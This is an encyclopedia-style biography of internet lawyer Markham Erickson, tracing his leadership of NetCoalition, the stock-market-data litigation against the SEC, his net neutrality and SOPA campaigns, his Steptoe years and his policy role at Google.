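# Markham Erickson: career in internet law and public policy at Google

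## Law practice in Washington and the NetCoalition trade group, to 2012

Markham Cho Erickson is an American internet lawyer. His *Written Testimony* (2025) to the US Senate's commerce committee lists him as a vice president of government affairs and public policy at Google. He leads the company's Centers of Excellence, a global team of specialists in how law and policy apply to technology and the internet.

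Erickson came to Google from private law practice in Washington. For part of his time in practice, he also ran NetCoalition, a trade association of internet companies. Companies fund trade associations to represent their shared interests to lawmakers, regulators and courts. Large associations employ their own lobbyists, lawyers and press officers. A small one can avoid most of that by engaging a law firm. A partner becomes executive director, the firm's office serves as the association's address, and the association hires other firms when it needs a trial lawyer or a publicist. The partner can treat the association much like any other client, though a demanding one, and keep up the rest of the practice. Lobbying fits easily into this work because many Washington lawyers lobby as well as litigate. A firm that lobbies for a client has to file disclosures four times a year and is supposed to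 report the end of the engagement, as ProPublica notes in *Lobbying by NetCoalition.com*.

In 2012, Erickson signed NetCoalition's comments on privacy codes of conduct to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. He signed as executive director and general counsel of NetCoalition and as a partner at the law firm Holch & Erickson. The signature block lists the same street address for both organizations, Suite 585 at 400 North Capitol Street, and an email address at the law firm.

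### Education and early practice

Erickson majored in English literature at Wheaton College and earned a law degree with honors from George Washington University, according to *Markham Cho Erickson*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The biography does not give the year of either degree or specify which of the two American colleges named Wheaton he attended.

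According to the same biography, Erickson represented internet companies from the start of the commercial internet in the mid-1990s. When the law firm Steptoe & Johnson announced that he was joining as a partner, it credited him with more than 20 years of experience in internet law and policy (Steptoe, 2013), which would mean he started by early 1993. The mid-1990s seems the safer date, because there was very little commercial internet work for lawyers in 1993. Neither account names his first employer.

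Steptoe also credited Erickson with an "integral role" in formulating many federal laws, among them the Communications Decency Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the CAN-SPAM Act on junk email. The firm was introducing a new partner to prospective clients and did not specify what he did on any of these laws, so the list is better read as a record of bills he worked on for clients than as a measure of his influence over them. The White House gave him a more definite role, appointing him to represent the United States on internet speech and regulation at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. CNAS gives no date for the appointment, but Steptoe mentioned the work in March 2013, so it came before then.

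Holch & Erickson was probably formed in 2004 or soon after, when Kevin McGuiness left McGuiness & Holch. McGuiness, a former chief of staff to Senator Orrin Hatch, had left Capitol Hill in 1991 and founded that firm, which specialized in legislative and regulatory matters. According to his own account, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Kevin S. McGuiness*, he left the firm in 2004 to set up a new business. The Holch in both firms' names was Niels Holch, a former chief of staff to Senator Mitch McConnell. NIRI's *Niels Holch*, a biography from an association for investor relations professionals, treats McGuiness & Holch as the predecessor of Holch & Erickson, and Eggerton's *Erickson Joins Steptoe as Partner* calls Erickson a founding partner of the later firm. None of these accounts dates the founding of Holch & Erickson or places Erickson at McGuiness & Holch beforehand, though the history of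 NetCoalition makes it quite likely that he worked there.

### Who founded NetCoalition

Nine companies formed the group in July 1999, initially as NetCoalition.com: Amazon.com, America Online, DoubleClick, eBay, Excite@Home, Inktomi, Lycos, theglobe.com and Yahoo. They ran most of the busiest sites on the web, and the coalition estimated that 90% of web users visited at least one of their sites. Microsoft was "conspicuously absent" (Route Fifty, 1999).

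The group's first aims were fairly general. Route Fifty listed them as open, competitive standards and user confidence in online transactions. In *Internet lobbying group*, an email to a list for cryptographers, Bellovin (1999) wrote that the Wall Street Journal's report on the launch also listed privacy regulation among the group's concerns. Bellovin was surprised that it didn't include encryption, which the industry and the government were then disputing. In an early campaign on privacy, the nine members ran banner advertisements that sent their users to an information site. E-Commerce Times' *Industry Coalition Launches Privacy Campaign* presented the campaign as an attempt to persuade the public that the industry could police itself.

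Reports from 1999 do not support the claim, made in some descriptions of Erickson's career, that he founded NetCoalition. Potter, in *Net Heavy Weights Join Forces*, quoted Daniel Ebert as the person who would coordinate the coalition's Washington operations, and E-Commerce Times interviewed Ebert in the same role. McGuiness then served as executive director while at McGuiness & Holch, apart from a leave of absence to manage Hatch's short presidential campaign in the 2000 primaries, and he was still signing letters under that title in September 2003.

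The earliest dated mention of Erickson is from 3 March 2004, when Rupley (2004), in *Critics Assail Proposed Database Law*, quoted him as NetCoalition's director of federal policy. The article covered a House bill to protect databases, which would have given the owners of large collections of facts a new right against people who copied from them. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1991 that nobody can hold copyright in a fact, such as an address or a stock quote. McGuiness had set out NetCoalition's objections in a letter to two House committee chairmen six months before the article. NetCoalition (2003) argued that existing law already protected databases and that the draft would have made internet providers liable for what their users sent, which might force them to monitor it. In March, Erickson pointed to the law professors who had since joined the opposition.

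An SEC order cites a letter of 6 November 2006 from NetCoalition's executive director and general counsel, "Markham C. Erikson" (misspelled). Erickson therefore took over between March 2004 and November 2006, most likely when McGuiness left the law firm in 2004. NetCoalition used the same suite and telephone number under McGuiness in 2003 as under Erickson in 2008, which suggests that the law firm kept the job of running the association as its partners changed.

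Steptoe's 2013 announcement may have contributed to the belief that Erickson founded NetCoalition, because it describes him as helping to form "two leading Internet coalitions". It does not name NetCoalition, and the sentences that follow are about the Internet Association, a newer trade group, and a coalition for open internet rules, which are probably the two coalitions. Erickson may have done legal work for NetCoalition in its first years without appearing in the press, but the documented account is that he joined an existing group and rose to lead it.

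### A small staff and outside firms

Erickson's NetCoalition had a different membership from the 1999 group. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit put its membership at about 20 companies in 2010. In a letter on a copyright bill, NetCoalition (2010) named seven of them: Amazon, Bloomberg, eBay, Google, IAC, Yahoo and Wikipedia. Expedia was listed as a member by October 2012. Of the nine founders, only Amazon, eBay and Yahoo remained. Google, a very young company in 1999, was now among the largest members.

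NetCoalition's agenda had also become more legal. The IT History Society lists its aims as balanced copyright, trademark and data-protection law; consumer protection that lets people make informed choices about their personal information; and limits on the liability of companies that host, locate or give access to other people's content. Liability had been central to the 2003 letter on databases, and it was an issue again in the group's fight against the Stop Online Piracy Act in 2011 and 2012.

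NetCoalition did this work with very few staff. It often hired outside lobbying and public relations firms, according to Associations Now's *One Internet Association Forms, Another Winds Down* (2012), while Erickson both led it and ran a law practice. ProPublica's record of one engagement lists a single lobbyist, Jonathan Band, on bills about copyright enforcement, orphan works (works whose owners cannot be found) and foreign libel judgments, with contacts at the Copyright Office, the Patent and Trademark Office and the US Trade Representative. This kind of arrangement is cheap and lets a group buy expertise as each issue arises, but it makes it hard to tell how much of NetCoalition's output was Erickson's own work.

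### The case over stock market data

The best documented piece of that work concerns stock market data rather than the web. In May 2006 the stock exchange NYSE Arca asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, for permission to charge for "depth-of-book" data, which show the orders waiting behind the best current price and which it had been giving away. In the appeals court's opinion, *NetCoalition v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Henderson (2010) gives the example of an investor who wants to sell 3,000 shares when the best bid is $10 for only 1,000. Depth-of-book data show bids for another 1,000 at $9.99 and 1,000 more at $9.98, so the investor knows beforehand that the whole sale will bring $29,970. The exchange proposed to charge a broker-dealer $750 a month for the feed, plus up to $30 a month for each professional subscriber's device and up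 to $10 for each non-professional's.

NetCoalition presumably cared about the fees because Bloomberg sells financial data and Google and Yahoo ran popular finance pages. SEC staff approved the fees on 12 October 2006. Erickson's letter of 6 November gave notice of a challenge, and NetCoalition petitioned the commissioners to review the decision eight days later. The commissioners agreed. SIFMA (2008), a trade association of securities firms and banks that joined the case, believed this had never happened before.

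In June 2008 the SEC published a draft order approving the fees on new reasoning. If an exchange faced "significant competitive forces" in setting a price, the SEC would accept the price unless there was a substantial reason not to. Erickson, again writing as executive director and general counsel, replied on 10 July with a letter enclosing a report that NetCoalition had commissioned from the economist David Evans. NetCoalition (2008) accepted the SEC's test for the sake of argument but disputed how the SEC had applied it. Evans argued that each exchange's order book is unique, so a trader who needs to see the orders on a big exchange cannot use a small exchange's data instead. NYSE Arca and the New York Stock Exchange, which together handled 53.6% of trading in NYSE-listed stocks, had the same owner, which would not undercut itself. The SEC had also argued that exchanges had no monopoly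 power because few professionals bought such data. Evans replied that a monopolist's high price would have the same effect. Erickson concluded that a court of appeals could reverse an order based on this evidence.

The SEC issued its order in December 2008 anyway, and NetCoalition and SIFMA challenged it in court. On 6 August 2010 the court held that the law allowed the SEC to rely on competition in judging fees, but that the SEC had not adequately explained its approval or supported it with substantial evidence. The court vacated the approval and sent the matter back to the SEC, according to National Law Review's *DC Circuit Vacates Proposed Fee*.

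The winning argument, that the evidence failed the SEC's own test, had appeared in Erickson's 2008 letter. He acted as the client's chief lawyer and signed the filings at the SEC, and NetCoalition brought in the economist. Carter Phillips argued the case in court, with four other lawyers on the brief, and Erickson is not among the counsel listed. The law firm Willkie (2010) announced the result as its own victory for Bloomberg and NetCoalition.

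### The Internet Association takes over

The Internet Association, a larger group than NetCoalition, launched in Washington on 19 September 2012. Its 14 member companies included NetCoalition members Amazon, eBay, Google and Yahoo, and newer firms such as Facebook, LinkedIn and Zynga. Its president was Michael Beckerman, a former congressional aide. Mitchell (2012), in *New Internet lobbying group takes on Big Media*, contrasted the new group with the film and music industries, which had been lobbying for decades. The association called itself the first to represent the internet economy, according to *New US lobby calls for 'free, innovative' Internet* (2012), although NetCoalition had already represented internet companies for 13 years.

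The Internet Association differed from NetCoalition mainly in its resources. It had four full-time employees, while an aide told the newspaper The Hill that NetCoalition was much leaner than the typical trade association. Forming a new group also let the companies start over on policy. The Internet Association shut down at the end of 2021, after policy disputes among its members and the departure of Microsoft, which had joined after the launch. Axios' *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* (2021) quoted a source who said that losing Microsoft had put the group in a financial crisis.

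Erickson moved to the new group with the member companies, but as a lawyer and no longer as head. Associations Now reported in October 2012 that he would be its outside counsel, a lawyer retained from a private firm. By March 2013 Steptoe was calling him its general counsel. Neither source gives the date he took that title, and he may well have done the same work under both.

NetCoalition's closure became public on 24 October 2012, when The Next Web's *As the Internet Association steps up, the venerable NetCoalition will shut down* (2012) relayed The Hill's story. Three law firms had filed papers ending their lobbying for the group, and Erickson confirmed that it would wind down, though it could not close at once because it still had cases in court. One was a second challenge to market data fees, which NetCoalition and its fellow petitioner lost in 2013. According to Justia's *NetCoalition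 v. SEC* (2013), the court held that a change Congress made to the law in 2010 barred it from reviewing the SEC's refusal to suspend such fees.

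## The campaigns on net neutrality and the Stop Online Piracy Act

Erickson became a public figure through two campaigns that overlapped with the stock-data litigation. From 2007, speaking for the Open Internet Coalition, he pressed for federal rules to stop telephone and cable companies from interfering with internet traffic. In 2011 and early 2012 he fought the Stop Online Piracy Act on behalf of NetCoalition. The bill would have required companies to block some websites to protect copyright. He was a partner at Holch & Erickson throughout both campaigns.

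Net neutrality is the principle that internet access providers should not block, slow or favor particular lawful traffic. Under a strict version, a cable company that sells both television and internet access could not slow down films from Netflix to protect its own channels, or sell Netflix faster delivery than its rivals get. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telecommunications and broadcasting, adopted a policy statement setting out four principles for internet access. It was unclear whether the FCC could enforce them, and none prohibited discrimination. Erickson's coalition asked the FCC to settle whether the principles were enforceable and to add a fifth against discrimination, in an early filing that the advocacy group Public Knowledge announced on its behalf.

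### The Open Internet Coalition

Mark (2007), in *New Coalition Touts National Broadband Policy*, described the Open Internet Coalition as new on 25 May 2007, but no source gives its exact founding date. That day, more than 50 companies and organizations, including Amazon, eBay, Google and Skype, signed the coalition's letter asking Congress for a national broadband policy. Its members also included groups such as Public Knowledge and the Media Access Project, which had wanted net neutrality laws for years.

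By that autumn Erickson was executive director, and Microsoft and Yahoo were no longer members, according to Next TV's *Open Internet Coalition Opens New Network-Neutrality Front*. He wrote to John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, to ask for hearings. His letter cited Verizon's blocking of text messages from an abortion-rights group and Comcast's cutting off of heavy users without warning. He sent it after AT&T removed anti-Bush lyrics from the webcast of a Pearl Jam concert. Verizon had already reversed its decision, and AT&T blamed a contractor. Comcast said that it contacted only a tiny fraction of customers, whose usage was equivalent to sending 13 million emails a month. The letter's examples were rather weak, since text messages are not internet access and Comcast was objecting to volume. The FCC later found that Comcast had been impeding uploads through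 BitTorrent, a file-sharing program, which was a better example.

Erickson both spoke and lobbied for the coalition. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Open Internet Coalition* lists him and one other lobbyist, with filings covering the Senate and the FCC.

### The case put to the FCC in January 2010

In October 2009 the FCC proposed to turn its principles into binding rules and to add rules on discrimination and transparency. Erickson signed the coalition's comments, which ran to more than 90 pages, on 14 January 2010. The members named in them included Google, Netflix, Twitter, Sony Electronics, library associations, Consumers Union and the media reform group Free Press. DISH Network, the satellite television company, also joined but noted that it did not necessarily endorse everything in them. The copy on the website of one member, the Association of Research Libraries, still has an editing note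 in the margin, labeled "ME1", with a request for statistics more recent than 2002. The initials are presumably Erickson's, which would mean that he also edited the text.

The Open Internet Coalition (2010) wanted a ban on discriminating against, or in favor of, any lawful content, application or service, with an exception for reasonable network management. It opposed a weaker ban on "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination. It argued that the internet had developed for 40 years under a strict standard in practice, and that Congress had written strict standards into parts of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It also warned against borrowing the FCC's precedents, arguing that lax enforcement of an earlier rule had let local telephone companies drive independent long-distance companies out of business.

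Most of the economic argument came from two professors, Nicholas Economides and Christiaan Hogendorn. Access providers had complained that companies like Google used their networks for free. Economides replied that everyone already pays for a connection. Households and websites each pay their own provider, and the providers pay the operators of the long-distance "backbone" that links them. A fee for reaching a household would be an extra charge from a company that the website has no contract with.

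Economides also described what would happen if a provider sold a fast lane by slowing down the ordinary one. Every video company that could afford the fee would pay it, for fear of losing customers. Their videos would then arrive at the same speed as before, but their costs would be higher, and companies that could not pay would close. The coalition called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. The provider would also have a reason to keep the ordinary lane slow, because otherwise companies would not need to pay for priority.

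Hogendorn's argument was about spillovers, which are benefits to people outside a transaction. The owner of a swimming pool can charge swimmers for nearly all the benefit they get. An access provider cannot do the same when someone uses a new voice application to take a distance-learning course, because part of the benefit goes to the society that gains an educated person. A provider setting a fee will therefore ignore some of the harm if the fee drives people away. Hogendorn tried to quantify part of this harm using studies of other networks, which suggested that consumers value a 10% increase in compatible users about as much as a 5% price cut. Losing 30% of those users would then harm consumers about as much as a 15% price rise. The coalition acknowledged that nobody had estimated the total value of the internet's network effects, and the 30% was only an illustration.

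The coalition proposed a test for network management with a shifting burden of proof. A user would first have to show that a practice discriminated. The provider would then have to show that the practice served a legitimate purpose, such as relieving congestion or blocking spam, and was "narrowly tailored" to it, with as little discrimination and harm as reasonably possible. The coalition wanted the same rules for wireless networks, with their limited capacity considered case by case. It opposed counting the filtering of unlawful content as network management, partly because access providers would have to make legal judgments about what their customers sent.

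### The economists' reply

Eisenach and other economists opposed the rules in *Net Neutrality Regulation* (2010), a declaration to the FCC. They argued that regulation can improve welfare only where the market has a defect, such as market power, and that the evidence showed no defect large enough to justify these rules. Most households could choose between at least two broadband providers, and 97% of those in Verizon's territory could get both Verizon broadband and a cable modem. Network operators earned modest profits, and Google's profit margin was two to three times theirs. The economists considered the spillover models speculative and noted that many of them assumed a monopoly or a cozy duopoly. They argued that most of the conduct the FCC wanted to ban would probably benefit consumers, and that existing law could deal with the rest case by case. Verizon supported Eisenach's work in coordinating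 the declaration, and no other signatory was paid.

Operators also warned that investment would fall. A report by New York Law School's communications policy institute and a research company forecast hundreds of thousands of lost jobs, as summarized in *FCC Pursues Negotiations with Broadband Heavyweights* (Eddy, 2010). The coalition had already answered the investment argument by citing AT&T, which increased its investment during two years under a nondiscrimination merger condition. One company over two years is weak evidence, but the job forecast depended on assumptions about how far investment would fall.

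The two sides disagreed most about whether competition solves the problem. The economists thought a provider with rivals could not profit from mistreating traffic. The coalition thought rivals made little difference, because switching is costly and a website can reach a subscriber only through the subscriber's own provider. The coalition's point seems right, but it shows only that providers could charge websites, not that the charges would do more harm than good.

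### The closed-door talks

In April 2010 a federal court ruled that the FCC had not justified its authority to act against Comcast over BitTorrent, which also put the proposed rules in doubt. Erickson told reporters on 13 April that the FCC should quickly reclassify broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which governs telephone companies as common carriers. Otherwise, almost half of the initiatives in its national broadband plan would be in jeopardy, Next TV's *Open Internet Coalition Says FCC Needs To Go Title II Route* reported. FCC chairman Julius Genachowski proposed a "third way" that would apply only a few of the Title II rules. Members of Congress increasingly objected even to that, according to Eggerton's *FCC Seeks Stakeholder Input on Clarifying Broadband Authority*, and Genachowski said he was open to other solutions.

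Genachowski's chief of staff, Edward Lazarus, then began meeting companies privately to look for a narrow bill that both sides could support. The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks on 21 June. Lazarus responded with a blog post and attached a letter from Erickson disclosing the meeting's purpose and participants. Erickson listed representatives of Verizon, AT&T, the National Cable & Telecommunications Association, Google and Skype, Gaitonde (2010) reported in *FCC Chief of Staff Defends Closed Door Meeting with Telecom Lobbyists*. Lazarus, Paul de Sa and Zachary Katz attended for the FCC.

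Free Press objected that the FCC was letting the industry negotiate the public's interests with no member of the public present. It also rejected Lazarus's argument that the FCC's disclosure rules did not apply because the talks were about legislation and took place outside its formal proceedings. Free Press's president, Josh Silver, argued in *FCC Makes Excuses for Secret Meetings, Abandons Transparency* (2010) that the rules applied if the talks concerned FCC action, and that if they concerned a bill, the FCC was doing something worse by secretly planning legislation with the largest companies. Andrew Schwartzman of the Media Access Project, who had not been invited to the talks, told Next TV in *Public Interest Groups Take Aim At FCC Stakeholder Meetings* that the agency should leave legislating to legislators.

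This was awkward for Erickson, because Free Press and the Media Access Project were both members of his coalition. Companies in the coalition were taking part in talks that its public interest groups were denouncing. Erickson stayed in the talks. In July, Eggerton's *FCC Continues To Work On Legislative Answer To BitTorrent* named him and Google's Richard Whitt among the major players in the search for a compromise, along with the heads of policy at AT&T and Verizon and the president of the cable association.

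Lazarus called off the talks on 5 August after news that Verizon and Google were making their own deal, according to Free Press' *FCC Calls Off Closed-Door Meetings Under Public Pressure* (2010). Next TV's *Sources* reported that the deal split the participants over whether the rules should cover wireless networks and "managed services", which providers sell separately over the same lines. Google had been one of the coalition's most important members, and the coalition had asked in January for the rules to cover wireless fully.

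### The December 2010 rules

The FCC adopted its rules by three votes to two on 21 December 2010. The official text, *Preserving the Open Internet* (2011), required fixed and mobile providers to disclose how they managed traffic. Fixed providers could not block lawful content, applications or services, or harmless devices, and could not "unreasonably discriminate" between lawful traffic. Mobile providers could not block lawful websites, or any applications that competed with their own voice and video calls, but the rule against unreasonable discrimination did not apply to them.

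Erickson's coalition persuaded the FCC more on the economics than on the wording of the rules. The FCC cited the coalition's comments that a provider ignores much of the harm its fees do to innovation, and it declined to require a finding of market power before acting. It also removed unlawful content from the definition of network management. But it rejected the strict ban on discrimination. It also rejected the "narrowly tailored" test, which it thought might constrain engineers too much. It said only that paid priority deals were unlikely to pass the new standard, and noted that it had no evidence of any US provider making them.

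Free Press' *FCC Net Neutrality Order a ‘Squandered Opportunity’* (2010) called the rules industry-written and full of loopholes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another coalition member, regretted in *FCC Approves Open Internet Rules* (2010) that the rules did not ban paid priority, but it credited two commissioners with improving the protections. According to CCIA's *Evolution of Open Internet to 2015 Success* (2015), a court later threw out the rules because the FCC had relied on the wrong legal basis, the weakness that Erickson had urged it to fix in April 2010.

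### Erickson's analysis of SOPA

Representative Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) on 26 October 2011. It had nine original co-sponsors from both parties, including Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Six days later, Erickson (2011) published *H.R. 3261, “Stop Online Piracy Act” (“SOPA”)*, an 11-page analysis of the bill's first title for NetCoalition. He argued that the 80-page bill went far beyond the worst foreign sites, which sold illegal goods to Americans from outside the Justice Department's jurisdiction. He did not dispute the aim of reaching those sites.

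Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue a "foreign infringing site" and serve the court's order on four kinds of American company, which would have five days to act. Without first going to court, private rights holders could also send payment firms and advertising services a notice about any site "dedicated to the theft of U.S. property", whether foreign or American.

| Type of company | Duty under the Attorney General's court order | Duty on a private notice |
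|---|---|---|
| Internet access providers | Block subscribers' access, including by stopping the site's name from leading to its address | None |
| Search engines | Stop showing direct links to the site | None |
| Payment firms | Stop completing payments to the site | Cut off the site within five days |
| Advertising services | Stop doing business with the site | Cut off the site within five days |

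NetCoalition's members had a stake in most of these rows: Google and Yahoo ran search engines and sold advertising, and eBay owned PayPal.

Erickson's main objection was that SOPA would undo the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Under the DMCA, a company that hosts other people's material is safe from liability if it removes infringing items when the owner complains, and it does not have to monitor its users. SOPA targeted whole sites. A site could qualify as "dedicated" to theft if a portion of it enabled or facilitated infringement, or if its operator deliberately avoided confirming that infringement was likely. Erickson argued that a whole social network could qualify because of one user's page, or a whole marketplace because of one merchant's counterfeits. A site could send a counter-notice, but a payment firm that had cut it off would not have to restore service. Investors would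 lose the certainty they had under the DMCA, because complying with it would be no defense against claims under SOPA.

He then discussed the companies receiving the orders, which had to take "technically feasible and reasonable measures". A judge who decided they had not done enough could demand more. He thought the definition of a search engine was loose enough to include any site with a search box. A payment firm or advertising service that resisted a private claimant could face financial penalties, and the claimant did not need to own the copyright or trademark at issue. The bill also gave companies immunity for voluntarily cutting off a site they reasonably believed was illegal. If a rights holder threatened to sue a company for helping an infringer, the company would therefore have a strong reason to drop the accused site, which could not seek compensation.

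The remaining objections concerned security and censorship. The domain name system translates a name like wellsfargo.com into the numerical address of a computer. Erickson wrote that blocking sites at that level was easy to get around and conflicted with DNSSEC, a ten-year effort to guarantee that users reach the genuine site. People who wanted a blocked site would switch to untrustworthy foreign lookup services and pick up malware. Undemocratic governments could also cite the law to justify their own blocking, and other countries could copy its broad claim of jurisdiction to sue American companies.

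The objection about whole sites was the strongest because it followed from the bill's definitions. Courts might still have read "dedicated to" more narrowly than Erickson feared. His claim that malware would spread through the network "like any virus" was less precise than the engineering point required.

Supporters replied that piracy was causing serious damage and that existing law could not reach it. Media companies put the cost in the billions of dollars, according to a CNN report reproduced in CCIA's *PIPA/SOPA Blackout* (2012). The US Chamber of Commerce said that rogue sites threatened more than 19 million American jobs, though this figure does not measure how many jobs were actually lost. Companies such as 3M, Adidas and CVS backed the bill. In December, Smith offered a weaker version, which NetCoalition also rejected, according to TPM.

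### The "nuclear option" and the blackout

In *SOPA opponents may go nuclear and other 2012 predictions*, dated 29 December 2011, McCullagh (2011) imagined Google, Amazon and Facebook turning their home pages black and asking users to contact Congress, which he called the political equivalent of a nuclear option. Erickson was much more cautious. He said that there had been "some serious discussions" and that it had never happened before. He said this was because involving users in politics was sensitive, but added, "It may happen." He also told Fox News that Mozilla had held a blackout day, Wikipedia had talked about one and a number of companies had discussed it.

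Other outlets reported the discussions as plans. International Business Times' *SOPA Bill 2012* reported that Erickson said plans were already under way, but in the quotation directly below, he said only that companies had talked. Channel Futures' *Web Giants Consider 'Nuclear Option' Blackout to Fight SOPA* (2012) reported that he had confirmed the "nuclear option" was under consideration, and described what it would be like if all the sites went dark. He did not say in any of his quoted remarks that Google, Amazon, Facebook or Twitter had agreed to shut down.

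On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia replaced its pages with a message that began "Imagine a world without free knowledge". Google and Facebook stayed online. Google covered its logo with a black bar and linked to a petition, and Craigslist made visitors read a notice about the bills before they could reach its listings, according to *Internet's dark day anti piracy bills take a beating*, an article on Senator Maria Cantwell's website. Google later reported 4.5 million signatures on its petition. Wikipedia said that about 160 million people had seen its blackout page and that eight million had used it to look up their representatives. Congress never passed SOPA.

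## Partner at Steptoe, then leader of Google's policy Centers of Excellence

Erickson joined Steptoe & Johnson as a partner five months after news broke that NetCoalition would close. Steptoe announced the move on 14 March 2013. He joined the Telecom, Internet & Media practice, which Pantelis Michalopoulos headed, in the Washington office. The firm had more than 500 lawyers and other professionals in nine offices. Erickson said that its litigation team and international presence would let him do more for his existing clients, who included the Internet Association and the coalition for open internet rules.

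He later chaired the firm's Internet, Telecom, and Technology practice group, according to an undated biography from the Practising Law Institute. Michalopoulos still headed the telecom practice in about 2017, when the firm hired a former FCC general counsel, according to Next TV's *Ex-FCC General Counsel Sallet Joins Steptoe & Johnson*. If both names refer to the same group, Erickson probably took over in 2017 or later. He also co-chaired the firm's diversity committee and sat on its hiring committee. He worked for clients on FCC and Justice Department investigations, complaints, rulemakings and mergers, and on copyright questions.

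The White House appointed Erickson to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development before he moved to Steptoe. No source gives a more exact date, the president who appointed him, or the meetings he attended. His biographies describe his whole career before Google as private practice, so the appointment was probably an occasional assignment, not a full-time government job.

### Defending the 2015 net neutrality rules

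According to his Practising Law Institute biography, Erickson was the lead counsel for internet firms on net neutrality from the start of the debate. Court records from his Steptoe years show that he worked on the two largest cases, but as one of many lawyers.

Both cases depended on two categories in the Communications Act. A "telecommunications service" carries information of the user's choosing without changing it, and its provider is a common carrier under Title II. An "information service" lets users store, process or retrieve information, and Title II does not apply to it. The FCC had classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002. The 2010 rules failed in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2014 because they treated access providers as common carriers while the FCC still classified them as information service providers.

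On 26 February 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, as Erickson had urged in 2010. It set aside many Title II requirements and adopted five rules to keep the internet open. Erickson had written to the agency a week earlier as counsel to COMPTEL, a trade association of communications companies that compete with the large carriers.

Access providers sued, and Erickson helped defend the FCC. He and three Steptoe colleagues represented COMPTEL, DISH, Netflix and the network operator Level 3, which had joined the case as intervenors. He was also the first-named lawyer on a brief from the Internet Association, which took part as an amicus curiae, an outsider that offers the court its views. The Internet Association (2015) disclosed that the lawyers who wrote its brief also represented the four intervenors. Netflix had a part in both briefs Erickson worked on, as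 an intervenor and as a member of the association.

The association had grown from 14 members to 36, still including Google. Its brief was mostly about economics and centered on a "virtuous circle". An open network lets anyone launch a service without permission. New services make people want faster connections, so access providers invest in their networks, and faster networks make further services possible. Erickson and his colleagues pointed out that users once considered 56-kilobit modems state-of-the-art, while the FCC now defined broadband as 25 megabits per second, about 450 times as fast. They also quoted comments in which Time Warner Cable and the American Cable Association had themselves endorsed the virtuous circle.

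They then argued that the circle could break because each provider controls access to its own subscribers. The Open Internet Coalition had made this point in 2010 and the court had accepted it in 2014, so it was safe to repeat. Rising speeds were weaker support for the new rules, because cable companies had built much of that capacity during 13 years in which Title II did not apply to their broadband. Erickson's side could answer that providers had mostly not interfered with traffic in those years, but that would support openness rather than any particular legal category.

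Cogent Communications et al.'s *Joint Brief for Intervenors* (2015) relied on the Supreme Court's 2005 *Brand X* decision, which had upheld the FCC's classification of cable broadband as an information service. The Court had found the word "offering" in the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency's reading. The intervenors argued that the same deference allowed the FCC to classify broadband as a telecommunications service instead, and that the companies now suing had always acknowledged this discretion.

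The appeals court agreed on 14 June 2016 and rejected every challenge, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The list of counsel in the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2016) names Erickson twice, once for each brief. Michalopoulos and Kevin Russell, a lawyer for the public interest groups, argued for the intervenors in court.

### Fighting the repeal

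Less than two years after that victory, in January 2018, the FCC, under a new chairman, released an order that returned broadband to the information service category. The order repealed the 2015 rules on providers' conduct, kept a duty to disclose network practices, and barred states from imposing stricter rules.

Erickson represented Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and COMPTEL, by then called INCOMPAS. They were two of the 13 petitioners in the *Joint Brief for Petitioners* (Mozilla et al., 20 August 2018). The Internet Association supported them as an intervenor but used other lawyers.

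The FCC had given two reasons for its change. First, it said that broadband gives subscribers the capability to retrieve and process information, whoever does the processing. The petitioners replied that this contradicted the statute. Second, it said that providers bundle access with information-processing features, mainly the domain name system and caching, which stores copies of popular material close to users. The petitioners argued that these features help run the network, and the statute's definition of an information service excludes features used for the "management, control, or operation" of a telecommunications system.

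The petitioners also disputed the FCC's claims that disclosure, antitrust law and consumer protection law would restrain access providers, and that the 2015 rules had caused a fall in investment. They objected that the agency had excluded consumer complaints from its evidence and ignored its own earlier findings about providers' incentives to harm websites.

On 1 October 2019, the D.C. Circuit rejected most of these objections in *Mozilla Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*. The court upheld the new classification but struck down the ban on stricter state rules, because the FCC had not shown that it had the authority to impose one. It also told the agency to reconsider the effects on public safety, access to utility poles and Lifeline, a subsidy for low-income subscribers.

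Erickson's side won in 2016 and lost the main issue in 2019 under the same doctrine of deference to the agency. When the statute is ambiguous, the court accepts either category as long as the agency explains its choice. The intervenors had defended the FCC's discretion in 2016, when they liked the result, which made it harder to argue in 2019 that the statute allowed only one answer. The petitioners gained most from the ruling on state law, which let states try to write the rules the FCC had dropped.

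### The move to Google

No source gives the date Erickson joined Google. The brief of August 2018 still lists him at Steptoe, with a Steptoe email address. The court's opinion of October 2019 also names him, but it lists everyone who worked on the briefs, so he may already have left. His earliest dated appearance for Google was on 25 October 2021, before the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) gives his title as vice president, government affairs and public policy.

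He therefore joined between August 2018 and October 2021, probably in the second half of that period, because in June 2019 another executive, Leslie Miller, was supervising the group of policy experts that Erickson now leads. Erickson may have been hired as Miller's replacement. By October 2021 Miller was a vice president for YouTube and testified alongside him.

The British committee was examining a draft law on illegal and harmful material online. Its chair, Damian Collins, asked whether Google would object to a legal duty to keep illegal advertisements off its services. Erickson wanted the bill to leave out advertising, which UK regulators already oversaw. He said the government expected the bill to cover about 24,000 organizations, and that adding advertising could extend it to millions of businesses. Google already required financial firms to show that the UK's financial regulator had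 approved them before they could advertise. It had blocked nearly 3.1 billion advertisements in 2020.

Collins replied that Google should not object to a law requiring what it said it already did. He wanted the law to make platforms remove advertisements once somebody had exposed them as fraudulent, not to regulate every advertiser. Erickson's figure of millions was not an answer to that narrower proposal, and he resorted to citing proportionality and offering further talks.

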